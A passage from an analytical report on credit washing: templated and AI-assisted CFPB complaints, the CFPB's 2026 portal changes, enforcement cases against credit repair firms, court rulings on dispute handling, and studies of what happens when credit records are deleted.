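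The largest analysis of the complaints' wording is *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, an August 2026 post on the blog Frank on Fraud. Frank McKenna, who wrote it, is chief fraud strategist at Point Predictive, which sells fraud-detection tools to lenders. His employer benefits when lenders worry about credit washing, which is a reason to check his conclusions, and others can repeat his count because the data are public.

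McKenna downloaded all 17,119,590 complaints in the CFPB's public database as of 27 July 2026. About 3.8 million included a narrative, the person's written account of the problem. He had Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, put the narratives in lower case, remove extra spaces and find those that matched word for word, including spelling mistakes. The model also searched for near copies, which it defined as texts at least 82% similar.

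The analysis found 1.7 million exact matches, or about 2 million including near copies. The share of narratives that matched another word for word rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 59.3% in 2025. 204 texts, each filed at least 1,000 times, accounted for 886,847 complaints. People filed the most common one, a privacy notice citing the Fair Credit Reporting Act, 93,287 times, and about 30,000 of those copies contain the same grammatical error. The notice circulated in TikTok videos, and sellers on Gumroad and Etsy charged between $5 and $15 for it. Another of the 204 texts is a flowery account of identity theft that a Texan filed in February 2024. Over the next 309 days, it appeared in 5,097 more complaints from 32 states.

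Thousands of people can't have written the same paragraph independently, so this is strong evidence of mass copying. But the 59.3% figure probably overstates how much people copied from each other, because someone who sends one original account to all three bureaus produces three identical narratives, and the public database has no personal identifier to link them. The form did not allow this in 2015, so part of the rise since then may come from the change to the form. The 204 most common texts are more reliable evidence of copying, because few individuals would file the same text a thousand times. They make up about 23% of all published narratives and half of the exact matches.

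The narratives may also be unrepresentative, because people had to opt in to publication (Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*). McKenna's figures imply about 1.2 million narratives in 2025, or 18% of that year's complaints. The 724,000 that matched another narrative are 11% of all complaints that year. Templates could be more common in the unpublished complaints if credit repair companies prefer to keep their texts private, or less common if they tell people to agree to publication.

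Copying is even weaker evidence that a claim is false. The FTC publishes a sample letter for disputing errors. Identity theft victims must make particular statements to have a bureau block an entry, and may well copy them from someone who succeeded. The privacy notice raises a different problem, because it may not dispute any recorded fact. According to the CFPB, many people complain that a bureau violates their privacy by compiling information about them at all.

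### Do templates win more relief?

McKenna argues that people use templates because they work. Companies gave non-monetary relief on 45.8% of templated complaints, compared with 20.6% of complaints generally.

Much of that difference could come from the subject of the complaints. In 2025 companies reported non-monetary relief on 40% of credit reporting complaints, but on only 5% of those about checking and savings accounts and 3% of those about mortgages. Templated complaints are mostly about credit reports, so they would get relief more often than average even if the templates' wording had no effect. Without the complaints that companies returned, most of which the public database omits, the 2025 rate for credit reporting is about 44%, close to the rate for templates. The comparison is rough because the 44% includes templated complaints.

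Differences in filing year can also create a gap in relief rates between templated complaints and others. Suppose a company granted 5% of all complaints in 2021 and 40% in 2025, whatever their wording. If 10% of the templated complaints and 60% of the others dated from 2021, and the rest from 2025, the templated complaints would have a relief rate of 36.5% and the others 19%. The bureaus' actual relief rates have varied about as much over time, and in 2025 they also differed greatly from one bureau to another. Isolating the effect of a template requires comparing complaints about the same problem, to the same bureau, in the same year.

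The public database excludes complaints that a company returns as suspected fraud. If a bureau returned many templated complaints, the database would also overstate their success rate.

### How much of the text comes from language models

A search for exact matches finds complaints pasted from a template but misses those that a language model has reworded. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the style of language models in 687,241 complaints, beginning in January 2022. It estimated the mixture of human and machine writing that best explained the wording of the whole collection, without labelling individual complaints. In tests on mixtures the researchers had made, the method estimated 12.2% when 10% of the text came from a model, and 26.5% when 25% did.

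The method attributed 1.5% of the text from the months before ChatGPT to language models, which was a false positive. Its estimate then rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% by August 2024. AI use was higher in large urban areas (18.2%) than elsewhere (10.9%), and slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees. The researchers regard their figures as a lower bound because they can't detect text that people edited heavily or that imitates human writing well.

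These estimates suggest that AI writing caused less than half of the growth in 2024. Complaints rose by about 1.53 million that year. If language models wrote 17.7% of the year's complaints, that would be about 564,000. Even if none of these would have been filed without AI, they would account for only 37% of the increase. The true limit could be higher, because the researchers measured the share of text rather than the share of complaints and may have missed some AI writing. Their data also end before the doubling of 2025, and AI agents have become much more capable since.

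### Whether AI-written complaints win more relief

*The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) studied 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. It counted a complaint as probably AI-written only if a detection program gave it a score of at least 99%. By this strict test, the probable AI-written share rose from almost zero to 9.8% by March 2024. After ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief on 49.3% of the probably AI-written complaints and 39.9% of the probably human ones.

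People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers looked for factors that affect AI use but should not otherwise affect relief. They chose how many households in a person's ZIP code have internet access and how many residents speak a language other than English at home. Using these to predict AI use, and controlling for the content of the complaint, they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 4.9 to 8.9). They also found that people who used AI would otherwise have been less likely to get relief.

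The method fails if either feature affects relief in some other way. Neither feature predicted relief in 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, which is reassuring. But templates also spread after 2022, and McKenna found that their use clusters in certain ZIP codes, especially in Texas, Florida and Georgia. If templates and AI spread in the same places, the estimate attributes to AI some of the effect of templates and of the businesses that sell them, and a test on older data would not detect this.

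The researchers' three experiments avoid that problem. ChatGPT edited real complaints to improve their presentation without changing the facts, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer the complainant money.

| Experiment | Participants | Gain from editing |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 301 | 0.31 points |
| People with experience in finance | 303 | 0.32 points |
| Experience in finance, with edited and original texts of equal length | 406 | 0.17 points |

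In an earlier pilot, complaints that had actually won money scored 4.75 on this scale, and unsuccessful ones scored 4.20. Editing therefore raised a complaint's score by about a third to just over half of that gap. However, the participants were only imagining the job, and a bureau that relies on software and standard replies may respond less to good writing.

Shin and colleagues see language models as an equaliser for people who struggle to write a convincing complaint. That is true for people with real errors, but the experiments changed only the presentation, so a false complaint could gain just as much. Suppose a keeper accepts 70% of true disputes and 30% of false ones, and better writing adds 6.9 points to both rates. The break-even share of false disputes then falls from 70% to about 68%. If the keeper had accepted only 10% of false disputes, the break-even share would fall from 87.5%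 to about 82%. More people with real errors would win, but a careful keeper would become somewhat worse at telling true disputes from false ones. The researchers propose that regulators audit companies to check that complaints with similar facts get similar answers, however well people write them.

### The 2026 changes to the complaint portal

The CFPB has instead tried to reduce the number of doubtful complaints. Its changes came in three main steps.

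| Date in 2026 | Change | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Warnings to dispute with the bureau first, and statements that people must accept | What the person claims |
| 24 June (announced) | Two-factor login for new online accounts | That the filer controls an email address and a mobile phone |
| 24 June (announced) | New wording that tells third parties to disclose their role | What the filer claims |
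| 24 June (planned) | Validation of addresses | That the address is usable |
| 14 August | End of published narratives | Nothing about the complaint |

None of these steps tests whether the disputed entry is wrong. A login code makes it harder for one person to open thousands of accounts in other people's names, but a credit repair company's client can give the code to the company. National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* reported in February that the agency was also considering a limit on complaints from a single phone number or internet address. That would slow bulk filing, but it could also block people who share a connection at a library or legal aid office.

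A further proposal could have a much larger effect. According to Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026), a law firm's summary, the CFPB is exploring a way for bureaus to return complaints unanswered if the person had not disputed the entry first. The effect depends on whose records are used, since Equifax and TransUnion confirm far fewer prior disputes than people report. Using the bureaus' own records, Equifax could return nearly two thirds of these complaints and TransUnion 70%. The CFPB says it is working with the bureaus on how to identify prior disputes.

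Consumer groups object that the changes hinder honest people. In National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three Credit Reporting Companies*, the group's deputy director, Diane Thompson, accused the CFPB of "deliberately creating barriers" at the bureaus' behest. Goodwin's summary confirms that the CFPB developed the changes with the three bureaus and other companies, though this doesn't show that the changes are unjustified. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) pointed out that the February warnings, which the CFPB built for credit reporting, appear before complaints about any product, including mortgages, and that the agency added them without formal notice.

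Whether the barriers improve accuracy depends on whom they deter. Suppose there are 600 true disputes and 400 false ones. If the new steps deter 30% of the true disputes and only 10% of the false ones, whose filers may have professional help, the false share rises from 40% to 46%. If they deter 5% of the true disputes and half of the false ones, it falls to 26%. Legal warnings seem more likely to raise the false share, and two-factor login seems more likely to lower it, at least when businesses file without their clients' cooperation.

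### The end of published narratives

To justify ending publication in August, the CFPB called the narratives unverified and one-sided, and said that publishing them had little use and often caused confusion. Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, replied that companies could publish their own response beside each narrative, and that no narrative appeared until the company had confirmed that the person was a customer. He also objected that the agency had consulted the public for 60 days before it began publishing narratives, but reversed the policy without any public consultation.

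Pluta's point about customers also applies to the complaints with matching text. The people they name were real customers, so bots inventing people can't explain the copied text. But a company that confirms a customer's identity has not confirmed their story, and a third party may have filed the complaint in the customer's name.

In the National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, Thompson described the decision to stop publishing complaints as hiding evidence of corporate wrongdoing. The decision also removes the best public evidence of gaming, since McKenna, Liang and colleagues, and Shin and colleagues all worked from published narratives. Older narratives remain in the public domain, according to *CFPB to stop publishing consumer complaints* (2026), a notice from the community bank trade group ICBA. But outsiders can no longer measure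 how many new complaints share a template or come from a language model.

The most recent monthly figure, from before any of the changes, is Frank on Fraud's count of a record 520,000 credit complaints in January 2026, compared with about 80,000 a month in 2023. If the number falls, readers won't be able to tell from the public totals whether the barriers stopped people who pasted templates or people with errors in their files. The CFPB still receives every narrative and could publish what share of them match one another without releasing the texts.

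## Enforcement cases and court rulings: how credit repair abuse works and what the filters reject

Matching text can show that thousands of complaints came from one template, but not who filed them or whether the disputed debts were real. Court records give more detail about individual companies, because regulators and judges have read their contracts and letters and heard from some of their clients. The records also help explain how credit bureaus screen disputes. The bureaus discard millions of letters a year because a third party seems to have sent them, whether or not the claims are true.

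### How credit repair companies earn money

According to the FTC, the credit repair company Financial Education Services charged as much as $89 a month for techniques that rarely worked and often harmed people's credit scores.

A credit repair company that charges a monthly fee is paid for sending disputes, whether or not any succeed. Suppose it disputes the same ten accurate entries every month and wins only when a furnisher fails to answer. If each dispute had the 6% chance of success seen in early 2004, about three of the ten entries would be gone after six months, and a client paying $89 a month would have spent $534. Fewer entries would probably be removed in practice, because some furnishers always answer.

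A fee for each deletion would tie payment to results, but the company would earn as much for erasing an accurate default as for removing a false one, and nothing for getting a wrong balance corrected. Under either arrangement, the company has little reason to ask clients which entries are wrong, since asking takes time and shortens the list of entries to dispute.

A false identity theft claim offers a faster result, because the bureau must block the entry without waiting for the furnisher.

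### The rules on credit repair

The Credit Repair Organizations Act, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids companies to make untrue or misleading statements to a credit bureau about a client's credit standing, or to advise the client to make them. The company can't charge until it has finished the work it promised, according to the consumer technology site Techlicious. Its contract must state the total cost, describe the services, estimate how long they will take and tell the client in bold type that they have three business days to cancel.

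Companies that sell by telephone face a stricter limit. According to the CFPB, they must wait at least six months after achieving the promised results, then document them, before they can collect a fee. A company that got an entry deleted in January could not collect a fee for it until July.

Most of these rules protect clients from the company and do less for the accuracy of credit files. The six-month wait helps people who would otherwise pay for a deletion that didn't last, but the FTC's audit found that deletions nearly always last. The ban on untrue statements does protect accuracy, but to enforce it a regulator must show that the disputed entry was right, which is much harder than showing that a company took a payment too early.

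Clients also break the law if they knowingly file a false identity theft report, according to FTC guidance reported by the Florida news site Space Coast Daily (2026). According to the same guidance, nobody can legally erase accurate, up-to-date negative information. This is a simplification, because a bureau must delete even an accurate entry if it can't verify it.

### Lexington Law, Credit Glory and other cases

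The largest case concerned the group behind Lexington Law and CreditRepair.com, which took in about $388 million in 2022. The CFPB sued, and in March 2023 a federal judge in Utah ruled that the companies had broken the telemarketing rule on advance fees, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Seeks $2.7B Settlement Against Credit Repair Firms For Unlawful Telemarketing Fees*. The companies filed for bankruptcy in June and closed about 80% of their business, including their call centres. In August they agreed to a $2.7 billion judgment, and the CFPB obtained a ten-year ban on them telemarketing credit repair.

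According to the property news site Inman (2023), regulators said that the group's marketing partners advertised fake homes, mortgages and rent-to-own deals, then transferred respondents to credit repair salespeople. These people were looking for housing and had not necessarily found an error in their credit files. A company that recruits clients this way will probably send many disputes about accurate entries. But the court ruled on the fees, so its decision doesn't establish how many of the disputes were false.

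The CFPB sent $1.8 billion to 4.3 million people, or about $420 each on average. The money came from a fund of penalties paid by companies that break consumer protection law, because the group was insolvent.

The FTC's case against Credit Glory, a network of 17 related companies, involves false disputes. According to the agency's announcement, reproduced in Lassen News' *FTC stops sprawling credit repair scheme that scammed consumers*, the companies bought search ads aimed at people looking for a debt collector or lender, and telemarketers then posed as that business. They typically asked for one dollar, supposedly to verify the caller's identity or review their credit report, then charged several hundred dollars plus recurring fees. The FTC alleges that the companies disputed legitimate debts and sometimes filed false reports on IdentityTheft.gov without their clients' knowledge.

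On 4 August 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona froze the defendants' assets and appointed a temporary receiver in *Federal Trade Commission v. Credit Glory LLC*. The judge found good cause to believe that the business had taken in at least $172 million through unlawful practices. The order was temporary and issued without notice to the defendants, and the court has yet to decide the case.

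The FTC had made similar allegations before, accusing the owners of The Credit Game of lying to credit bureaus and, in some cases, filing false identity theft reports. According to the FTC, they also sold customers a "business opportunity" that amounted to starting their own credit repair scheme. A company that sells its method can profit from gaming even if the disputes fail. In Texas, a judge halted the business of Alex Miller Credit Repair after similar allegations about identity theft reports, according to *Deceptive Credit Repair Operation that Filed Fake Identity Theft Complaints is Stopped*.

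| Case | Stage | Sum | What the sum represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexington Law and affiliates | Settlement, August 2023 | $2.7 billion | Judgment against insolvent companies |
| Massachusetts telemarketers | Final judgment, December 2025 | $36.2 million | Fees charged since 2013 |
| Financial Education Services | Refunds, March 2026 | $10.9 million | Money the FTC sent to customers |
| Credit Glory | Temporary order, August 2026 | At least $172 million | Net revenue, as estimated by the court |

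Defendants may pay very little of a large judgment. In the Massachusetts case, described in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Commonwealth of Massachusetts File Suit*, the court suspended the redress judgment because the defendants couldn't pay. They owed $20,000, less than 0.1% of the fees. The court also banned them from credit repair and debt relief for 25 years, which may matter more.

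### Why the cases can't show how common abuse is

Regulators learn about credit repair companies largely from unhappy clients. Clients whose accurate defaults were erased have no reason to complain, and the lender whose record disappeared may never learn who was responsible. Enforcement cases therefore probably overrepresent gaming that failed. The FTC says that Credit Glory's disputes and identity theft reports did not improve its clients' scores. If that is right, the scheme mainly harmed the clients and did little damage to the credit files.

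Revenue gives a rough idea of how many disputes one business could send. If the Lexington Law group's clients had all paid $89 a month, its 2022 revenue would imply about 363,000 clients at any one time. One letter a month for each client would mean 4.4 million letters a year to each bureau. Equifax processes about 14 million disputes a year, so one large business could plausibly send a substantial share of them. But the $89 price comes from another company, and one letter a month is a guess. Even an accurate count of letters would not show how many were false, because some clients had real errors.

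The collapse of the group, the best-known business in the industry, did not reduce complaints either. It collapsed in 2023, and the number of complaints sent to the CFPB nearly doubled the following year. Its clients may have moved to other companies, or the group may have sent its disputes mainly to the bureaus.

### The frivolous label and the secret codes

The FTC and Federal Reserve Board report gives only one figure related to how often bureaus label disputes frivolous. TransUnion might have treated 5% of repeat disputes as frivolous, but it may have dismissed fewer.

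Repetition is a poor test of whether a dispute is valid. A credit repair company paid by the month will repeat a false dispute, but a consumer will also repeat a valid one if a careless furnisher rejects it.

The bureaus also relied on secrecy, keeping their list of 26 dispute codes from the public. A coalition of furnishers and other businesses told the agencies that, for some members, 30% to 40% of disputes arrived with a catch-all code such as "other". These codes made investigations slow and costly. People who knew the list could have described their errors to match a specific code.

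Secrecy probably hinders honest people more than experienced cheats. A company that files thousands of disputes can see which descriptions lead to deletions and infer much of how the system works, which someone who files one dispute can't do.

### Warner v. Experian: who sent the letter

A bureau can also refuse a dispute on the ground that it did not come from the person it concerns. The leading ruling is *Warner v. Experian Information Solutions* (Clifton, 2019), by a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The case was one of thirty similar lawsuits over letters from a company called Go Clean Credit. The court decided Trinity Warner's appeal on the facts of the case of another client, John McIntyre.

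McIntyre had signed a contract that let Go Clean Credit write letters in his name and use his electronic signature. In April 2015 the company sent Experian a letter disputing several negative entries. McIntyre testified that he had "absolutely no input" in preparing it and could not identify any disputed entry that was wrong. Experian replied to him in May that it had received a suspicious request and would not investigate. It told him to call or use its website if he believed anything in his file was inaccurate. He did neither, and Go Clean Credit sent several more letters.

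The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a bureau to investigate when a person notifies it of a dispute "directly". The court read this to mean without an intervening agency, and held that Experian had no duty to investigate letters that McIntyre had neither helped to write nor seen before they were sent. Warner argued that the refusal also breached the separate duty to use reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate. The judges disagreed because they considered it reasonable for a bureau to follow the specific rule on disputes.

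Clifton stressed that the ruling was narrow. The court did not decide what a bureau must do with a letter from a lawyer, a relative, or a credit repair company whose client had reviewed and approved it. These gaps matter because the Lexington Law group included a law firm, and any company can ask clients to approve a draft. Requiring approval would still help a little, because some clients would strike out entries they knew to be correct, and those who didn't would have to personally endorse a false statement.

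A bureau that calls a dispute frivolous must notify the person and explain why. The ruling also means that a bureau need not respond at all to a letter that doesn't count as the person's dispute. Experian wrote to McIntyre anyway, which gave him an easy way to raise any real error. Equifax told congressional investigators that it does not respond to mail it believes a third party sent.

### The discarded disputes, 2019 to 2021

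In October 2022 James Clyburn, who chaired a House of Representatives subcommittee on the coronavirus crisis, wrote to the CFPB about its investigation of the three bureaus. According to Clyburn (2022), the bureaus had discarded at least 13.8 million disputes without investigation from 2019 to 2021 because they suspected unauthorised third parties were involved.

| Bureau | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Source of the figure |
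|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 1.96 million | 1.89 million | 1.89 million | Subcommittee's estimate |
| Experian | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Experian kept no count |
| TransUnion | Not supplied | 3.40 million | 4.67 million | TransUnion's count |

The total omits Experian entirely and TransUnion's figure for 2019, so the true number could be much higher. However, the Equifax figures may be too high. Equifax said that third parties sent about 12% of its mail, and the subcommittee applied that percentage to all disputes, including any made online or by telephone. TransUnion's 8.1 million over two years is more reliable.

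TransUnion's discards rose by 37% in 2021, while the number of entries covered by the disputes it processed rose by less than 2%. Credit repair companies may have sent more letters, or TransUnion may have become stricter. It also seems to have discarded a larger share than Equifax. If its disputes covered as many entries on average as Equifax's, about 2.6 each, it discarded roughly 24% of what it received in 2021, twice the rate Equifax reported for its mail.

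The bureaus told Clyburn how they recognise third-party mail. Equifax looks for letters with the same wording and format from the same ZIP code. Experian considers the wording, font, ink colour, envelope and attachments. TransUnion gave its staff a guide to credit repair letters that lists multiple envelopes of the same size, colour and type as a sign.

These signs can identify letters sent in bulk, but they don't show whether a disputed entry is wrong. Standard white envelopes are very common. The CFPB publishes template letters for disputes, and it has found that bureaus dismissed legitimate complaints that used them. A ZIP code test could penalise neighbourhoods where many people file disputes. Neither the CFPB nor the subcommittee gave a count of genuine disputes lost this way. Clyburn asked the CFPB to consider auditing a sample of the discarded disputes, which would give an estimate.

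An invented example shows what such an audit might find. Suppose a bureau receives 1,000 letters, each about one entry. Credit repair companies send 400 of them, and a quarter of those concern real errors. Individuals send the other 600, and 80% of those concern real errors. The filter discards 90% of the companies' letters and mistakenly discards 5% of the individuals'.

| | Letters | True disputes | False disputes |
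|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 580 | 420 |
| Discarded | 390 | 114 | 276 |
| Investigated | 610 | 466 | 144 |

The filter cuts the share of false disputes from 42% to 24%. But if the bureau accepts 70% of true disputes and 30% of false ones, the filter hardly improves accuracy. The net gain in correct entries would be 280 without the filter (406 corrected, 126 made wrong) and 283 with it (326 corrected, 43 made wrong). The bureau would conduct 390 fewer investigations and erase fewer accurate records, but about 80 people would keep errors that it would otherwise have corrected.

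Most of the true disputes lost in this example, 90 out of 114, come from people who had a real error but hired a credit repair company. A letter like the one Experian sent McIntyre would let many of them try again, and few people would call to lie about entries they had never chosen to dispute. Telling people that their letter was rejected is therefore probably a cheaper way to recover true disputes than perfecting the analysis of envelopes.

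Now that the criteria are public, they may also work less well, because a company can change its paper and use a language model to reword each letter. Individuals who copy a government template have no reason to think they need to disguise it.

Even after screening, most of the disputes the bureaus processed did not succeed. Clyburn published the outcomes, which can be compared with the trade association's figures for 2004.

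| | No change to the disputed information | Updated | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bureaus, early 2004 | 22% | 54% | 24% |
| Equifax, 2021 | 53% | 42% | 5% |
| Experian, 2021 | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| TransUnion, 2021 | 51% | 26% | 24% |

The share without any change has roughly doubled. False disputes may have become more common, or furnishers may confirm entries with less care. The comparison is imperfect because the 2004 figures cover only disputes sent through the electronic system. TransUnion deleted about five times the share of disputed entries that Equifax did, although each handled more than 36 million. Equifax may record some changes as updates that TransUnion would record as deletions. If the difference is real, a false dispute is much more likely to succeed at TransUnion.

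Equifax closed some CFPB complaints by treating them as disputes. In 2021, about 35% of the entries in those complaints were eventually updated or deleted, compared with 47% for ordinary disputes. Equifax's official relief rate therefore left out many successes, though an update may only have added a recent payment. From 31 May 2022, a week after the subcommittee opened its investigation, Equifax's policy was to assume that every complaint sent through the CFPB came from the person or an authorised representative.

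### Ingram v. Experian: what a furnisher may refuse

When a bureau does forward a dispute, the furnisher can't apply its own filter, as Restrepo (2023) explained in *Stefan Ingram v. Experian Information Solutions* for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania.

Stefan Ingram said that someone had opened a Comcast account in his name at an address where he had never lived. He complained to Comcast, which asked for proof of residence, a driving licence, a police or incident report and a notarised identity theft affidavit. He did not send the affidavit, and Comcast passed the debt to the collector Waypoint Resource Group, which reported it to Experian.

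Ingram then disputed the entry through Experian, which forwarded his statement that the account was not his. A Waypoint employee updated his address and confirmed his name and Social Security number, but did not look into the alleged fraud. Ingram's lawyers calculated from the company's records that the check took 13 seconds. Waypoint kept reporting a balance of $769.

The trial judge ruled for Waypoint because Ingram had supplied too little evidence, so the company could treat his dispute as frivolous. The Third Circuit reversed in October 2023. Under the Act, a furnisher may dismiss a frivolous dispute it receives directly from a consumer, and a bureau may dismiss one sent to the bureau, but a furnisher may not dismiss a dispute as frivolous when it comes through a bureau. The CFPB and FTC had argued the same in a joint brief, described in the CFPB's *Ingram v. Waypoint Resource Group,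 LLC*. The appeals court sent the case back to decide whether the 13-second check was reasonable.

The rule helps people like Ingram, who may find it hard to get a notarised affidavit and a police report. It also lets anyone avoid a furnisher's demand for documents by disputing through a bureau instead. A credit repair company can do this as easily as an identity theft victim, and the furnisher must investigate both disputes.

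How much protection this gives depends on what counts as a reasonable investigation. A furnisher that only compares a name and social security number will confirm almost every fraudulent account, because thieves use their victims' real details. It will also reject almost every false claim of identity theft, because the details match there too. To tell Ingram's dispute from a false one, Waypoint would have needed evidence from outside its file, such as where he lived when someone opened the account. Gathering that evidence takes time, and the bureaus' own staff have little. The hours the bureaus reported to Clyburn work out to about 70 seconds per disputed entry for Equifax's employees in 2021, and about 21 seconds for Experian's.

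## Natural experiments: what happens when accurate records disappear

Court records show how companies try to get true entries deleted, but they rarely show what happens afterwards to the client or to other borrowers. Nobody could run a proper experiment, since it would mean erasing true defaults from randomly chosen credit files and letting banks lend on what remained. Some laws and rule changes have come close to such an experiment by removing true information from many files on a set date. Economists have compared the people affected with similar people whose files stayed the same.

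The results apply to honest disputes too. A lender who sees no bankruptcy on a file responds the same way whether the bankruptcy never happened or someone had it erased. The extra credit that follows a deletion is therefore an estimate of what a borrower gains when a bureau removes a bankruptcy entry, whether the entry was wrong or accurate. Removing an accurate entry also hides a real risk from the lender.

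### Bankruptcies that drop off after ten years

US law requires credit bureaus to stop reporting a bankruptcy ten years after the court declares it. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market*, used Experian's records of 44,353 people who had a Chapter 7 bankruptcy on file in July 1994. In Chapter 7, a person gives up assets above a legal limit and the court cancels most of their debts. Musto compared the change in people's credit scores in the year the record disappeared with the changes in other years after bankruptcy.

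People whose files were otherwise good gained the most. Those who had scored between the 40th and 50th percentiles of people without a bankruptcy overtook another 19% of that group. In a slightly wider group of fairly good scorers, credit card limits rose by about $1,800 more than in a normal year. People in the bottom tenth gained almost nothing. Someone with a dozen bad entries gains little from losing one, which may partly explain why, according to the FTC, Credit Glory's disputes did not raise its clients' scores. The same pattern means that a false bankruptcy does the most harm to someone with an otherwise good file.

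The gains did not last. Musto followed 2,888 people whose bankruptcy records had been removed by April 1996 and compared them with people who had started with the same score and no bankruptcy on file. The first group scored about six points higher than expected in April 1996 but eight points lower than expected by September 1997. They also owed about $8,200 more than expected and were more likely to be behind on a payment. Musto concluded that the extra credit had made them riskier.

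This is the weaker part of the study, because people who have been bankrupt may differ from others with the same score in ways that only show up later. Musto also had monthly data that could date the reversal more exactly, but it included only 96 people who had lost a record. Their scores were significantly lower than expected after 18 months but not after 24.

### What lenders lose and employers don't

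*Bad Credit, No Problem* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) uses a closer comparison group. People who file for bankruptcy under Chapter 13 repay part of their debt over three to five years. Credit bureaus choose to remove these bankruptcies after seven years, while Chapter 7 bankruptcies stay for ten. At seven years, Chapter 13 filers lose the record and Chapter 7 filers keep it, and the two groups had followed almost identical paths until then. The study uses Equifax data on about 300,000 people and tax records for 3.5 million, covering removals from 2002 to 2011.

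Credit scores rose by nine points, from an average of 594. Three years later, people whose record had been removed had credit card limits $1,328 higher than they would otherwise have had. Their average limit before the removal was $2,784. Their card balances rose by $781. The share with a mortgage rose by two percentage points in the first year, but only for people whose records disappeared from 2008 onwards, after lenders had become stricter.

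Dobbie and colleagues, unlike Musto, found no sign of later harm in the three years they could observe. Their evidence on this point is better because their sample is larger and their comparison is closer. But they found that the deleted records had been useful to lenders. People with a recently deleted bankruptcy were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years than other people with the same earlier score, 19.3% of whom did so. For mortgages, the difference was 11.1 points on a base of 11.7%. So the deletion doesn't seem to have made these borrowers riskier, but it hid their existing higher risk from lenders.

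These figures give a rough estimate of what a false dispute costs lenders. Among 1,000 people with a hidden bankruptcy, about 52 more than expected would fall behind on a card. If each had borrowed up to the average new limit of about $4,100 and repaid nothing, lenders would lose about $214,000, or roughly $210 per deleted record. The true figure for cards is probably lower, because most people who miss payments eventually repay something, but the estimate leaves out mortgages. It also covers only bankruptcies that are at least seven years old. A default from last year, which credit washing can also remove, is probably a much stronger sign of risk.

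Employers, by contrast, lost no useful information. The estimates rule out a rise in employment of more than 0.4 percentage points after the record disappeared, and a hidden bankruptcy was a poor predictor of whether someone would keep their job. If an employer rejects applicants because of old bankruptcies, a false dispute that removes one makes the file less accurate without making the hiring decision worse.

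This may not hold everywhere. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016) studied a Swedish change that shortened how long records of missed payments stayed on file, and found that a bad record did reduce people's chances of work. According to Dobbie and colleagues, removing it raised employment by about three percentage points. They suggest that a bad record is a stronger warning to employers in Sweden because financial trouble is much rarer there. In Sweden, 0.6% of households were behind on a mortgage in 2008, while in the US, 20.8% were late on some debt in 2007.

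### Chile deletes the defaults of a fifth of its adults

A comparison of people who lose a record with people who don't can't show whether the removal harms the second group. Lenders who can no longer identify past defaulters may treat everyone who resembles them as riskier. If so, people who never defaulted get less credit, and their loss makes the defaulters' gain look larger than it is.

*The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2019) studies a February 2012 law that made Chile's credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of anyone who had owed less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in unpaid debts at the end of 2011. The law covered about 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. According to press reports, it was meant to help people who got into difficulty after the 2010 earthquake.

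The researchers had records of 5.6 million bank borrowers. They trained a machine learning model to predict who would default, with and without the deleted records, to approximate how a bank's own estimate would change. They then tracked new borrowing over the next six months, using people whose predicted risk had barely changed as the comparison group.

| Effect of the deletion on predicted risk | People | Average change in predicted risk | Change in new borrowing | Total change in borrowing |
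|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by at least 15% | 608,000 | −29% | +11.8% | +10 billion pesos |
| Rose by at least 15% | 2.1 million | +22% | −6.4% | −30 billion pesos |

For every extra peso the first group borrowed, the second borrowed about three pesos less. Almost nobody in the second group had a default on record. The two groups' combined borrowing fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million. The typical interest rate on small loans rose from 26% to about 31% after the deletion and to almost 35% by the end of the year, while rates on large loans did not change.

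The losses fell most heavily on poorer borrowers, who looked most like the defaulters in other respects. Seth Zimmerman, one of the researchers, said in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that policies that restrict information often "hurt the kinds of people you intend to help". That was true of the poorer people who had kept up their payments, but the policy helped the 608,000 people whose apparent risk fell.

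The totals depend on the assumption that the deletion did not affect the comparison group. The researchers tested this by comparing people in that group who owed just under and just over the 2.5 million peso limit, and found no difference in their borrowing. The data cover only banks, although Chile's department stores had issued far more credit cards. The stores also lost more information, because banks could still see defaults at other banks through their regulator. Six months is also a short time, and three years later almost as many people had a default on record as before the law.

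Some loans leave the borrower worse off, so Liberman and colleagues also estimated the deletion's effect on the total benefit to borrowers and lenders. They concluded that the deletion increased by 66% the loss that arises because lenders can't tell safe borrowers from risky ones. The result depends on how competitive lending is. If banks had been charging safe borrowers 50% above cost and risky ones 100% above cost, the deletion's benefits would have roughly equalled its losses, because it would have moved credit towards the people whom banks were overcharging most.

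*Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, a study of US lending, had a more favourable result, finding that removing past bankruptcies from credit reports greatly benefits the people affected at a low cost to society. Scale may explain some of the difference, since about 4% of US credit files contained a bankruptcy in 2017, while Chile deleted the records of a fifth of its adults.

### The 2017 removal of court records in the US

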